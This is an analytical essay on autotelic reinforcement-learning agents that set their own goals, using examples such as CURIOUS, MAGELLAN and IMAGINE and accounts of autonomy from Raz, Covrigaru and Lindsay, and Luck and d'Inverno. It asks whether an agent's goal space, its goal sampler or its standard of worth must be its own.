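# Which part of a goal-generating agent must be its own: the goal space, the way it selects goals, or the standard of worth

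## How an agent that sets its own goals works, and what is claimed for it

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that selects its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The name joins the Greek words *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Many of these agents come from developmental robotics, a field that borrows from child psychology to build machines that learn, and are modeled on children at play. Children at play choose their own tasks, tend to skip those that are too easy or too hard, and so acquire one skill after another. Engineers would like machines to learn this way because nobody can list in advance every skill that might be useful in an open environment.

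A goal-generating agent has a set of goals it can represent, a policy that picks the next goal from that set, and a standard for judging which goals are more worth pursuing. A designer can write any of these by hand or let the agent learn it. People disagree about which of them must be the agent's own for it to count as determining its own goals, and that disagreement is hard to judge without knowing something about how the parts work.

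The idea of an agent that sets its own goals grew out of work on artificial curiosity. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) lists earlier methods that reward an agent for its prediction errors or its progress in learning. A survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, classes most of these as knowledge-based motivation, in which the reward depends on what the agent can predict and the agent need not represent any goal. Autotelic agents have competence-based motivation, in which the agent is rewarded for mastering goals it has set. In some recent systems a language model proposes the tasks, usually because a prompt or a fixed stage of the program requires it.

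### Goals in reinforcement learning

Most recent autotelic agents learn by reinforcement. An agent in a state s takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R returns a number, R(s, a, s′). By trial and error, the agent improves its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. It tries to maximize total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Formally, a task is a Markov decision process, {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the distribution of starting states and the reward function. In the standard problem, R belongs to the environment, and the agent receives the rewards but has no access to the function that produces them. An engineer who wants a robot arm to push a cube, for example, writes an R that rewards pushing.

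Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions, one for each goal. The policy takes both the state and the goal as input and outputs an action. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation of the goal (an "embedding"), such as the coordinates of a target point, and R is a goal-achievement function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached the goal. For a target point, R can be the negative of the distance between the gripper and the target, or it can return 1 if that distance is below a small threshold and 0 otherwise. For a goal expressed in words, such as putting a cylinder in a drawer, R can be a classifier that checks whether the state of the world matches the description.

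The survey adapts this from a psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. In the artificial version, being committed to a goal means that the policy takes z as an input. But neither z nor R contains any reason to commit to one goal over another. This doesn't matter in ordinary multi-goal learning, because the experimenter sets the goals.

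The engineer gives an autotelic agent a decision process without a reward function, {S, A, T, ρ₀}. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) explains that, unlike in classical reinforcement learning, the agent itself contains both the reward function and the function that samples goals.

### A robot arm and a lamp

A robot arm at a table with two cubes and a lamp will serve as a running example. The arm's agent can represent four families of goals: bringing the gripper to a point in space, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, stacking one cube on the other, and having the lamp lit when the attempt ends. The lamp switches at random, regardless of what the arm does, and is lit at the end of about half of all attempts. The agent has no information about this at the start. A designer wrote the four families and the tests of success, and chose the rule for selecting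 which goals to practise. The rule favours families on which the agent's success rate is changing.

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes a real system close to this one. A simulated arm faces two cubes and controls the position and opening of its gripper. Its goal families were Reach, Push, Pick and Place, and Stack, and in some runs the experimenters added up to seven distracting families, which concerned cubes that moved at random beyond the arm's reach. The experimenters defined all of these families by hand as a scaffolding for their study, and wrote that a fully general agent would have to construct its own. The lamp is a distraction like those cubes, but a more difficult one because the arm seems to succeed at it half of the time.

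### One turn of the loop

Colas and colleagues give the general procedure in pseudo-code. The agent starts with an empty memory and untrained modules: a policy, an achievement function, a goal space and a goal sampler. Then it repeats the following steps.

1. It observes the starting state: where the cubes lie, whether the lamp is on.
2. It samples a goal. The sampler takes the starting state and the goal space as inputs and returns a representation z, say a spot on the table for the first cube.
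3. It acts. With z as its second input, the policy drives the arm until the episode ends, and the agent stores each transition (s, a, s′) in memory.
4. It scores what it has done. The agent draws a batch of stored transitions, replaces the goals attached to some of them with other goals, and lets the achievement function compute a reward for each transition under its new label.
5. It updates its modules: first the policy, by reinforcement learning on the scored transitions, then the goal representations, the achievement function and the sampler.

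The relabelling in step 4, which researchers call hindsight learning, makes practice on many goals feasible. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a learner that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left. The attempt fails, but the learner can still use it to learn how to push the object to the left.

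Every reward in this loop comes from inside the agent, though the agent need not have helped make the function that computes it. Step 5 describes the most ambitious case. According to the survey, an agent may have to learn four things besides the policy, and only a few architectures attempt all four. The table matches these four to the components that matter here and shows what each corresponds to in the arm.

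| Learning problem in the survey | Component | In the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Representing goals by embeddings | Goal space | Coordinates for reaching and pushing, a simple label for stacking and for the lamp |
| Representing the support of the goal distribution, that is, which embeddings are valid goals | Goal space | The four families, with the range of targets allowed in each |
| Learning the distribution from which the agent draws its goals | Goal sampler | A probability for each family, then a random target within the family |
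| Learning the goal-conditioned reward function | Goal-achievement function | Distance thresholds, a check on the cubes, a check on the lamp |

The goal space is the set of goals that the agent can represent and could in principle select, and it accounts for two of the four problems. The goal sampler is the policy that picks the next goal from that space. When the sampler adapts to what the agent has learned, the order of its picks forms a curriculum. The table has no row for the selection criterion, which is the standard by which a goal counts as worth pursuing.

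The survey discusses standards of worth in its section on how to prioritise goals, where it presents them as techniques for tuning the goal sampler. Some systems favour goals of intermediate difficulty. GoalGAN, for instance, trains a generator to propose goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always. Other systems favour sparsely visited regions of the goal space, and others favour learning progress, the recent change in the agent's competence at a goal or family of goals. Colas and colleagues call all of these proximal objectives, which stand in for a distal objective that is hard to optimise directly, long-term improvement in performance. Choosing the distal objective and choosing a proximal one to stand in for it both involve a standard of worth. The pseudo-code covers all of this in one line, which updates the sampler without specifying the measure to use.

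### Reaching a goal and choosing it well

The architecture of Forestier and colleagues computes the two measures separately. After an attempt τ at a goal g, the agent first computes a fitness, f = f_g(τ), which is the achievement function under another name. It then computes an intrinsic reward from its knowledge so far, the goal and the fitness. This reward measures "the interest of the choice of g", and the agent uses it to update the policy that chooses goals. The designer can base the reward on the novelty of outcomes, on progress in prediction or on progress in competence. The agent also updates its action policies, its stored knowledge and even its goal space, but no step in the procedure changes the designer's rule for computing the intrinsic reward.

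The lamp example shows how far a goal's achievement and its worth can differ. Suppose the agent selects the lamp goal and waves the gripper about, and the lamp comes on. The achievement function returns 1, but if worth means learning progress, the goal was not worth trying. After a thousand attempts the agent still succeeds about half the time, as it did at the start, and a thousand more would change nothing. Now suppose it tries to stack the cubes and the upper one slides off. The achievement function returns 0, but if stacking used to always fail and now succeeds one time in ten, stacking was the better goal to try. An agent that chose goals by achievement alone would prefer the lamp.

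If only the criterion changes, the arm spends its time on different goals. The lamp looks ideal under a rule that favours intermediate difficulty, because the arm succeeds half the time. Colas and colleagues point out the weakness of this rule. A goal can seem half-mastered because the agent is still learning it or because the environment sometimes makes it fail, and in the second case there is nothing to learn. Forestier and colleagues make the corresponding point for learning progress with five imaginary learning curves, two of them flat. One flat curve belongs to an unreachable goal, such as moving an uncontrollable object, and the other to a goal at which the agent's competence never changes. An agent that follows learning progress stops favouring either. The goal space and the achievement functions stay the same in all these variations, which is the reason to treat the criterion as a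 separate component. It is usually part of the sampler's code, though, and the two may not always be distinguishable.

### What the claims amount to

Claims for these agents differ in strength, sometimes within one work. The survey's abstract describes autotelic agents as able to learn to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems. Later, the survey applies the term to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, even if a designer has fixed the representations, the goal space and the achievement functions. In the *CURIOUS* paper, Colas and colleagues contrast agents that do what an engineer wants with agents that choose for themselves, under the motto "do whatever you want, but be curious." The sampler is free to choose goals, but "be curious" is the engineer's instruction and sets the criterion for choosing them.

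Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, go further and connect these agents to autonomy. They start from the word's etymology, which is to decide by oneself (*autos*) on one's own rules (*nomos*). They imagine a "truly autonomous" agent that would decide what to do without any constraint, including our needs and expectations, and judge that it would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They therefore define autonomy more weakly, as the ability to set one's own goals and to learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. An agent remains autonomous in this sense even if a teacher influences its goal representations or its sampling strategy. This definition refers to goals where the etymology refers to rules, and it does not address the possibility that an agent may set its own goals by a rule it did not set.

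The shift follows an old difference between what engineers and philosophers mean by autonomy. In engineering, it usually means the capacity to operate without human guidance. Totschnig observes in *Fully autonomous AI* that this usage goes along with a fixed purpose. A self-driving car works out its own manoeuvres, but somebody else has decided that it should drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. In philosophy, autonomy has meant, since Kant, the capacity to give oneself the law, that is, to decide one's own goal or principle of action. An agent with a predetermined and immutable goal lacks this capacity. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two weak and strong autonomy and places them on a continuous spectrum. Weak autonomy is choosing the means to goals that others have given, and strong autonomy is setting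 one's own goals and values and, where necessary, revising one's standards of evaluation. The robot arm fits neither description. It does more than choose means, because it sets thousands of goals, but it always sets them by the same standard. If pursuing learning progress counts as its real purpose, that purpose is predetermined and immutable, and the arm fails Totschnig's test however often it changes its targets.

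It helps to distinguish three claims about such an agent. The weakest, operational independence, is that nobody gives the agent its goals while it runs. The second, self-selection, is that the agent's goal depends on its own states and learning history. The strongest, self-government, is that the agent directs itself by its own standards. Self-government requires ownership, and the competing views give different accounts of what makes a component the agent's own. It is not enough for a standard to be somewhere in the agent's code. What counts as part of the agent can even depend on how we describe it. Colas and colleagues, for example, turn the game-playing algorithm Agent57 into an autotelic agent simply by counting its sampling mechanism as part of the agent.

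Any view about which component matters must be tested against all three claims separately, because an agent can satisfy one and fail the next. An arm whose sampler picks among the four families at random is operationally independent, because nobody hands it goals, and it is autotelic by the survey's definition. But its choices do not depend on what it has learned, so it does not select its goals in the sense of the middle claim. An arm whose sampler follows learning progress does meet that claim, since two such arms with different histories will practise different things. Whether it also governs itself depends on whether the rule that favours progress can be the arm's own, given that a designer put it there.

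The middle claim can also hold for a different reason. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, trained an agent in a text-based world to freeze and boil water. In its basic form, the agent draws its goals uniformly from a list, like the arm with the dice. The list contains only goals that the agent has already achieved, so its history shapes its choices through the goal space rather than through the sampling. But after each episode a "social peer", here a simple program, names the goals achieved in that episode that it classes as relevant, and only those enter the list. As training goes on, the agent's goal space converges on the peer's.

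## The view that selecting among given goals is enough

On the least demanding view, an agent determines its own goals if it chooses which ones to pursue, regardless of who supplied them. In the survey by Colas and colleagues, an agent that selects its goals is already autotelic, and learning the other components only makes it a more advanced agent of the same kind. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, likewise describe autotelic agents as learners that can choose which goal to pursue. *Goal Exploration Processes*, an overview of the field, applies the term even to agents that know in advance every goal they can reach and only have to organise their practice.

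These definitions mostly serve to name a family of algorithms, so the argument that selection is enough has to come from what people ordinarily mean by choosing for oneself. Nobody thinks a woman's decision to become a nurse is less her own because nursing existed before she did. If setting a goal required inventing the options, hardly anyone would ever have set one, so it seems unfair to require this of a machine.

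### Two early accounts of autonomy

Covrigaru and Lindsay defend this position in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991). They wanted to explain why people see a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer, even though the computer is much better at solving problems. Their answer is that the dog has several goals and can choose between them. In their view, a system is autonomous if it can decide from one moment to the next which of its goals to act on, regardless of how it came to have them. They give the example of choosing between watching television at home and going to the movies, a decision that can be autonomous even though both options existed beforehand.

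Covrigaru and Lindsay also argue that a system needs built-in goals to have any of its own, contrary to the common suspicion that a goal somebody built into a machine can't be the machine's own. They reason that a system with knowledge but no built-in goals could only react to goals set by an outside agent, and those would be the outside agent's goals.

The goals the system chooses among must also be top-level goals, independent of each other and of everything else the system pursues. A program that breaks a problem into subgoals and picks among them does not qualify, because the subgoals depend on the goal above them. The chess computer has many subgoals but only one top-level goal, so it can never choose to do anything other than play chess. Covrigaru and Lindsay add supporting signs of autonomy, such as robustness in varied surroundings, selective attention, and freedom from programming,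 which means that others can teach the system through its senses but cannot alter it directly. They treat these signs as evidence of autonomy, but none is strictly necessary, and even all of them together do not guarantee it.

Whether the robot arm passes depends on how one counts its goals. Reaching, pushing, stacking and having the lamp lit look like four top-level goals, since the arm doesn't practise any of them as a step towards another. But one could also say that it practises all four for the sake of learning progress, which would give it a single purpose, like the chess computer. Covrigaru and Lindsay's definition favours the first description, because it defines a goal as the system's current state and a set of final states that would complete the goal, and no arrangement of gripper and cubes amounts to having made progress. They grant that a learning system has an implicit goal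 of improving its future performance, but they concentrate on explicit goals. The arm therefore passes only because their analysis sets aside the standard by which it chooses goals.

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) does include such a standard. Luck and d'Inverno call any object that serves a goal an agent, even if the goal is somebody else's, so a cup that holds your coffee is your agent for storing coffee. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. For example, greed is a motivation that may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Unlike the goal, greed does not describe a state of the world, and it does not derive from anything further. Luck and d'Inverno need motivations because, if every agent adopted its goals from another agent, the chain would have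 no beginning.

Their example is a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fixing tyres onto cars, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat.

For the arm, there is little difference between generating goals and selecting them, although generating sounds stricter. When the arm chooses pushing and then samples a spot on the table, it produces a specific goal that nobody wrote down, and a preference for learning progress led it to that goal. That preference fits Luck and d'Inverno's definition of a motivation fairly well. An arm that picks goal families at random has no such preference, so it is autotelic by the survey's definition but not autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's. However, their definition doesn't restrict where a motivation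 comes from. They define the factory robot's "achievement" as fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is plainly the factory's purpose.

### A sampler that follows learning progress

Following one sampler's calculation is the simplest way to judge how much selecting goals amounts to. In *CURIOUS*, Colas and colleagues gave a simulated arm a sampler that works in three stages.

The arm first measures its competence. In one episode out of ten it tests itself on a family chosen at random, without the exploratory noise it otherwise adds to its movements, and records a success or a failure. Its competence at a family is its success rate over a window of recent tests, 300 in the experiments. It then compares the latest window with the one before. The learning progress of family i, LP_i, is the absolute difference between the two success rates. Finally, it turns these differences into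 probabilities:

p_i = e/N + (1 − e) · LP_i / ΣLP

Here N is the number of families, ΣLP is the sum of their learning progress, and e is the share of choices that the arm makes at random. The first term gives every family a minimum of practice, so that the arm can find out whether a previously unlearnable family has become learnable. The second term divides the remaining practice in proportion to learning progress.

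Suppose e = 0.2 and the arm's tests give the following success rates for its four families.

| Family | Earlier window | Later window | LP | Share of ΣLP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Pushing | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Stacking | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Lamp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The progress values add up to 0.25. Pushing accounts for 0.20 of that, so its probability is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.69, while the lamp gets only the minimum of 0.05. The arm practises stacking more than twice as often as reaching, although it nearly always fails at stacking and nearly always succeeds at reaching.

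The lamp's zero is an idealisation, since two windows of 300 attempts at even odds will rarely produce exactly the same success rate. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and because the formula takes absolute values, chance rises and falls both count as progress. On average they give the lamp an apparent learning progress of about 0.03, not far below the real 0.04 for stacking. This would raise the lamp's probability from 0.05 to about 0.14. Longer windows would reduce the noise but would also make the arm slower to respond to real changes. Colas and colleagues already describe their estimator as slow. The arm can keep practising families it has mastered and turn late to families that have become learnable.

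Taking the absolute value also makes the sampler return to skills the arm is losing, and this benefit outweighs the drawback. A neural network that trains on one task can lose its skill at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose that the success rate later rises from 0.90 to 0.92 for pushing and from 0.30 to 0.40 for stacking, but falls from 0.96 to 0.80 for reaching. A sampler that counted only improvements would treat reaching as a family without progress and leave its probability at 0.05. With absolute values, the drop of 0.16 is the largest change, so the probability of choosing reaching jumps to about 0.51. The arm goes back to practising reaching, and the rise in its success rate keeps the probability high until the skill has returned.

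The sampler responds to the change in competence, not to the low level. If competence at reaching fell to 0.80 and stayed there for two full windows, its measured progress would return to zero, and the arm would go back to reaching only through random choices. The formula has no term for whether reaching is a skill worth keeping.

### Selection in a small and a large goal space

Colas and colleagues compared this arm with one that had the same network but chose families at random, running each condition ten times. In one test they included zero, four or seven distracting families, the ones about cubes out of reach, and the advantage of following progress grew with that number. With seven distracting families and four learnable ones, an arm that chooses at random spends nearly two thirds of its attempts on goals it can never reach. The experiments used e = 0.4, so an arm that follows progress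 would still spend about a quarter of its attempts on the distractions, even if it measured no progress on them.

The other main test concerned forgetting. In one run, the arm spontaneously got worse at picking up and placing a cube after about 80,000 episodes, and the sampler returned it to practising that task. The experimenters could not trigger forgetting at will, so they simulated a sensor failure for the comparison. After about 237,500 episodes, they shifted the arm's perception of the second cube by 0.05 units, the largest error the achievement function tolerates, and success at pushing that cube collapsed. The arm that followed learning progress needed 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of its earlier average performance, about 45% fewer than the 78,000 needed by the arm that chose at random.

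These results show that the sampler allocates practice well, but its choices are coarse because progress determines only the family of goals. Within a family, the arm draws its target uniformly at random, so its learning history explains why it is pushing a cube but not why it is pushing it to a particular spot. The experimenters also sorted the goals into families themselves, and in 2019 they reported that their quick tests had covered at most about ten learnable families.

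*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limitations with a language-model agent in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a scene. An agent told to grow a lion might see water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. It has to water the seed, feed the grown plant to the cow and then feed the grown cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions. Without the water, the agent can't carry out the instruction. The experiments used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% only required grasping an object, and about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

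The windows of *CURIOUS* do not work at this scale if every goal has its own record, because the 500,000 training episodes allow an average of only 20 attempts per goal. MAGELLAN therefore has the agent predict its competence. The small language model (248 million parameters) takes the goal and the scene as input, and an added network estimates the probability of success from the model's internal representation. This estimator learns from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. The system also stores older versions of the estimator and measures a goal's learning progress as the absolute difference between the predictions of the newest and oldest stored versions. The agent then samples individual goals in proportion to this difference, while the share of random choices falls from 100% to 20%. Because the model learns to represent related goals in similar ways, success at growing one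 plant also raises its estimate for plants it has never tried to grow.

Gaven and colleagues ran each method with eight random seeds. Among the methods without expert-made goal groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goals. On goals the agent had never seen, MAGELLAN's predictions of the agent's success were off by 0.11 on average. A method that kept a separate record for each goal was off by 0.53, because it had no information about new goals and predicted failure by default. A method that received the right groups from the experimenters was off by 0.09 and learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it had an advantage because one of those groups contained all the impossible goals.

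The experimenters also helped MAGELLAN by drawing a sample with a better mix of goals from the full goal space. Of the nearly 20 million goals in that space, 92% are impossible, and the agent's random exploration would have taken too long to find any it could make progress on. The experimenters caution against applying the results to real-world settings because the model was small and the environment was controlled.

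For the view that selection is enough, the main advance over *CURIOUS* is that the agent learns for itself which goals belong together. Its internal representations show no useful grouping of the goals at the start of training, but by the end they form clusters for grasping, for each kind of growing, and for different reasons why a goal is impossible. When the experimenters froze the language model so that these representations could not change, the agent got no further than growing plants. So its choices reflect an understanding of the goals that it acquired through practice. As before, the designers supplied the rule that it should prefer goals on which its competence is changing.

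### What selection establishes

Both systems satisfy the middle claim, self-selection, since their goals depend on their own competence and learning history. In the five runs that Colas and colleagues plotted in *CURIOUS*, the same program ended up with different priorities because its early experience differed. The arm always learned to reach first and to push second. After that, some arms learned to pick and place before they learned to stack, others learned to stack first, and in some runs the two skills developed together. A few lucky successes early on raised the measured progress on one family of goals, so the arm practised it more and got better at it.

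A designer could not have said in advance which order a given arm would follow, but that does not show that the goals are the arm's own. Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that, on the standard scientific view, dogs and chess computers are equally deterministic in principle, and a deterministic system can still be unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot mark the difference between them. The arm with the dice is harder to predict than the arm that follows progress, yet its choices have nothing to do with what it has learned. A better test is whether an arm would choose differently if its record had been different. If the success rates for pushing and stacking were swapped in the table, the progress-following arm would mostly practise stacking, while the arm with the dice would carry on as before.

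But even this test counts too many cases as self-selection. Suppose a piano teacher records a pupil's mistakes and uses the learning-progress formula to assign each day's exercises. The exercises depend on the pupil's history, just as the arm's goals depend on its history, but the teacher selects them. Self-selection therefore also requires that the selecting happens inside the agent, and it isn't obvious what that means for software. *Goal Exploration Processes* classes an agent as externally motivated if the code that generates its goals is part of the simulator, even though moving that code into the agent need not change any of the goals. The *MAGELLAN* experiments show how easily the sampler can be replaced. Gaven and colleagues stopped one agent at ten points in its training, gave it new goals and continued with each of four different samplers. The agent's skills carried over from one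 sampler to the next. If the sampler makes the goals the agent's own, it is odd that someone can replace it without removing anything the agent has learned to do.

A computer's operating system raises a similar doubt. Covrigaru and Lindsay use UNIX to show that acquiring goals is not enough for autonomy, since it acquires new goals whenever a user starts a process, yet hardly anyone would call it autonomous. But an operating system also selects among its goals. Its scheduler decides which process runs next, often by consulting its own record of how long each has been running or waiting. Covrigaru and Lindsay can't object that the processes came from users, since they allow the set of goals to be established in any way. To deny that UNIX is autonomous, they would have to appeal to their supporting signs, such as robustness and flexible interaction with the surroundings, which would mean that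 selection is not enough either.

Covrigaru and Lindsay could also reply that autonomy depends on how a system seems to observers. They say outright that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder" and that their criteria describe what leads people to ascribe it. On that view, the scheduler isn't autonomous because it doesn't seem autonomous to anyone. There is a little evidence on what observers respond to. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 62 out of 100 when a user had told it both what to achieve and how. The rating rose to about 80 when the AI chose the means. When it chose the goal too, the rating was 78, which was not significantly different. Causal ratings for a bank hack are a poor measure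 of autonomy, so the finding doesn't refute Covrigaru and Lindsay, but it also doesn't support the idea that observers attach special weight to choosing goals.

The most important objection for self-government is that the designer chose the formula. The success rates come from the arm's history, but the designer decided that changes in those rates should matter, that falls should count as much as rises, and that a fifth of all choices should be random. The formula turns the success rates into probabilities, and a random draw then picks the goal. On this account, the arm doesn't decide what to practise any more than a calculator decides the sum of the numbers somebody types in. The designer made a single decision about what is worth doing, and the arm applies that decision as its skills change.

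A defender can reply that human choices often look the same. The person who chooses the cinema over the television likes films on a big screen, dislikes staying in, and did not pick either preference that evening. Given those preferences and what was showing, her choice may have been as predictable as the arm's. If choices that follow from standing preferences are not one's own, hardly any human choices are. Luck and d'Inverno's regress argument supports this reply, because any explanation of why someone has a goal must eventually reach a motivation that did not come from a further goal. It would therefore be unreasonable to require the arm to choose without any prior standard, since people cannot do so either.

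This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a choice must be free of prior standards. But we count the trip to the cinema as the person's own choice because we take the preferences behind it to be hers. If we learned that someone had implanted her love of films the night before to sell tickets, we would have doubts about whose choice it was, even though she had selected in exactly the same way. The comparison supports the claim that the arm's choices are its own only if its preference for learning progress belongs to it as the woman's preferences belong to her, and no fact about how well the arm selects can show that.

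The defender could accept this and argue that an ordinary evening out doesn't involve self-government either. That seems right about many everyday choices. People often just do what they feel like, and then they may select their goals in much the same sense as the arm does. But the woman can also ask whether she goes out too much, and her answer could change what she wants from her evenings. The arm can detect that it has stopped making progress at pushing and switch to practising something else, but nothing it detects will lead it to give progress less weight.

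## The view that the agent must be able to extend its goal space

Some people think an agent determines its own goals only if it can add goals to its goal space, because a sampler can only pick goals that are already there. The robot arm's sampler divides its probability among four families of goals, and nothing the arm learns can give a fifth family any probability. Suppose a drawer stands beside the table. The arm may knock it open by accident a hundred times, but no family covers drawers, so the arm records no success, measures no progress and never tries to open it. Whoever wrote the list of families decided in advance which goals the arm could pursue.

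Colas and colleagues make the technical part of this argument in their survey. In most of the systems they cover, the agent samples goals from a bounded space that engineers defined. In others, the agent trains a generative model on the outcomes it has experienced and draws its goals from that model. Its goal space grows with its history, but it still samples only within the range of what it has encountered. A robot arm that had touched two points could aim for a spot between them, but not for one far beyond both.

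A goal space can also be enormous and still fixed. *Is this machine playing?* lists XLand, a set of simulated multi-player worlds, among the systems that expand the range of problems an agent meets in training, but the survey classes its goal space as pre-defined. XLand's goals are logical formulas built from a few relations, such as being near something or holding it. The designers chose both the relations and the rules for combining them, so an agent in XLand keeps meeting new goals without extending the space they come from.

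### Narrow options and other people's agendas

The main philosophical support for this view is Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, independence, and an adequate range of options.

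Raz defends the last condition with two imaginary cases. A man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, and escaping it takes all her strength and thought. Both make choices all day, but the man's are all trivial and the woman's all serve her survival.

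The chess computer that Covrigaru and Lindsay discuss resembles the hunted woman, because every move it considers serves a single end. The arm is more like the man in the pit. It can aim at thousands of spots on the table, but Raz holds that the variety of options matters more than their number, and that choosing among hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice.

An adequate goal space is harder to define. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, quotes Raz's test that people must have options that let them exercise, throughout their lives, all the capacities humans have an innate drive to exercise. These include moving about, using the senses and engaging the imagination. Wall objects that the test overlooks differences between individuals, and that the Old Order Amish would pass it although their community does not seem to support autonomy. The test works even less well for machines. The arm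 has only the drives its designer gave it, so a designer could make any goal space pass by leaving out the drives that the space doesn't satisfy.

Raz's condition also does not require people to invent their options. Wall observes that most of us form our plans from the options our society's practices make available. Raz therefore supports the demand for a wide and varied goal space, but a designer could meet that demand by writing a better list of goals.

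An argument from political science supports the view more directly, because it concerns who draws up the list of options. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who wins when a group makes a decision. They argued that a person who keeps an issue from coming up also has power, which a record of the votes won't show. A committee may vote freely on every item after the person who wrote the agenda has left out the outcomes she dislikes. The designer of a goal space has similar power over the agent, however freely the agent chooses within that space.

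The comparison is imperfect because the arm has no wish to open the drawer that the designer's list could frustrate. In one of Bachrach and Baratz's examples, a professor resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits there in silence, so he has a grievance before the meeting begins. The list may still restrict the arm, because a chairman who could prevent committee members from even thinking of an objection would have more power over them than one who only kept their objections off the agenda.

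These arguments support different demands. The man in the pit fell in by accident, so he has few options, but nobody controls them. Better options would solve his problem. An agent in XLand has a vast range of options, but its designers control that range, and solving this problem requires that the agent itself be able to change it.

### How IMAGINE recombines words into new goals

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an early agent that can extend its goal space to some extent. IMAGINE acts in a flat simulated world where it can move around, grasp objects and make some of them grow. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The experimenters' grammar yields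 256 achievable goals, all beginning with "go", "grasp" or "grow".

IMAGINE starts without any language. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent stores each description as a goal it can pursue later. The agent also uses the descriptions to train its own goal-achievement function, a neural network that determines whether a scene matches a sentence.

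To form new goals, the agent looks for two known sentences that differ in one word. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable. If it also knows "grasp green tree", it can produce "grow green tree", although nobody has described that outcome to it. The achievement function then scores its attempts, so it can practise the new goal without help.

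Of the 256 goals, the experimenters held back 64, which the caregiver never mentioned. Recombining the sentences for the other goals produced 136 new sentences, including 56 of the 64. The remaining 80 either made no sense ("go bottom top") or described something the world did not allow ("grow red lamp"). That makes 41% of the new sentences achievable, although Colas and colleagues report 45%. Over ten runs, agents that imagined goals succeeded at the held-back goals 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for agents that did not.

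For example, the caregiver described growing animals but never growing plants. In tests before the agents began to imagine goals, they brought plants food as often as water. Once they set themselves the goal of growing plants, their achievement function rewarded them only when they brought water, and they gradually did so more often, although nobody had told them that plants need water.

The agent still depended heavily on its designers, who wrote the grammar, the caregiver and the substitution rule. The caregiver also placed the necessary objects in the scene whenever the agent announced a goal. The agent's dependence on descriptions lessened with time. When the caregiver spoke only during the first tenth of the episodes, imaginative agents still did better on the held-back goals than unimaginative agents that received descriptions throughout. In NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020),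 the reviewers found the environment "quite simplistic" and thought a richer grammar and goal space would improve the work.

The experimenters could work out in advance every goal that IMAGINE might imagine, and they printed the list. It omits the eight held-back goals that mention flowers, because the agent had heard no sentence containing "flower". So IMAGINE has a larger support than an agent without imagination, but the sentences it knows and the substitution rule determine that support, just as the designer's list determines the arm's.

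If this disqualifies IMAGINE, however, it may disqualify people too, since the woman who decides to become a nurse learned the concept from others. Any process that produces new goals has limits, and no agent could have set all of them. The view is more plausible if it requires only that the agent's own activity add goals that its designer did not choose one by one. IMAGINE meets this requirement, though only in a small way.

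### Language models as writers of goals

A language model already has words for almost everything that people have written about. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), such a model plays two roles. As the challenger, it tries out the software tools in its environment, then writes a task and a verification function, which is code that checks whether an attempt has succeeded. As the executor, it trains on the collected tasks. For example, if the tools give access to a shop's order records, the challenger might write the task of cancelling the cheaper of a customer's two orders, together with code that checks the records afterwards.

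In CURIOUS, the designers wrote both parts of a goal, the representation and the achievement function, by hand. IMAGINE composed some of its own representations and learned its achievement function from a caregiver's descriptions. In the self-challenging agent, the model writes both parts, so it controls the goal space and the achievement function within the limits of the tools its designers provide.

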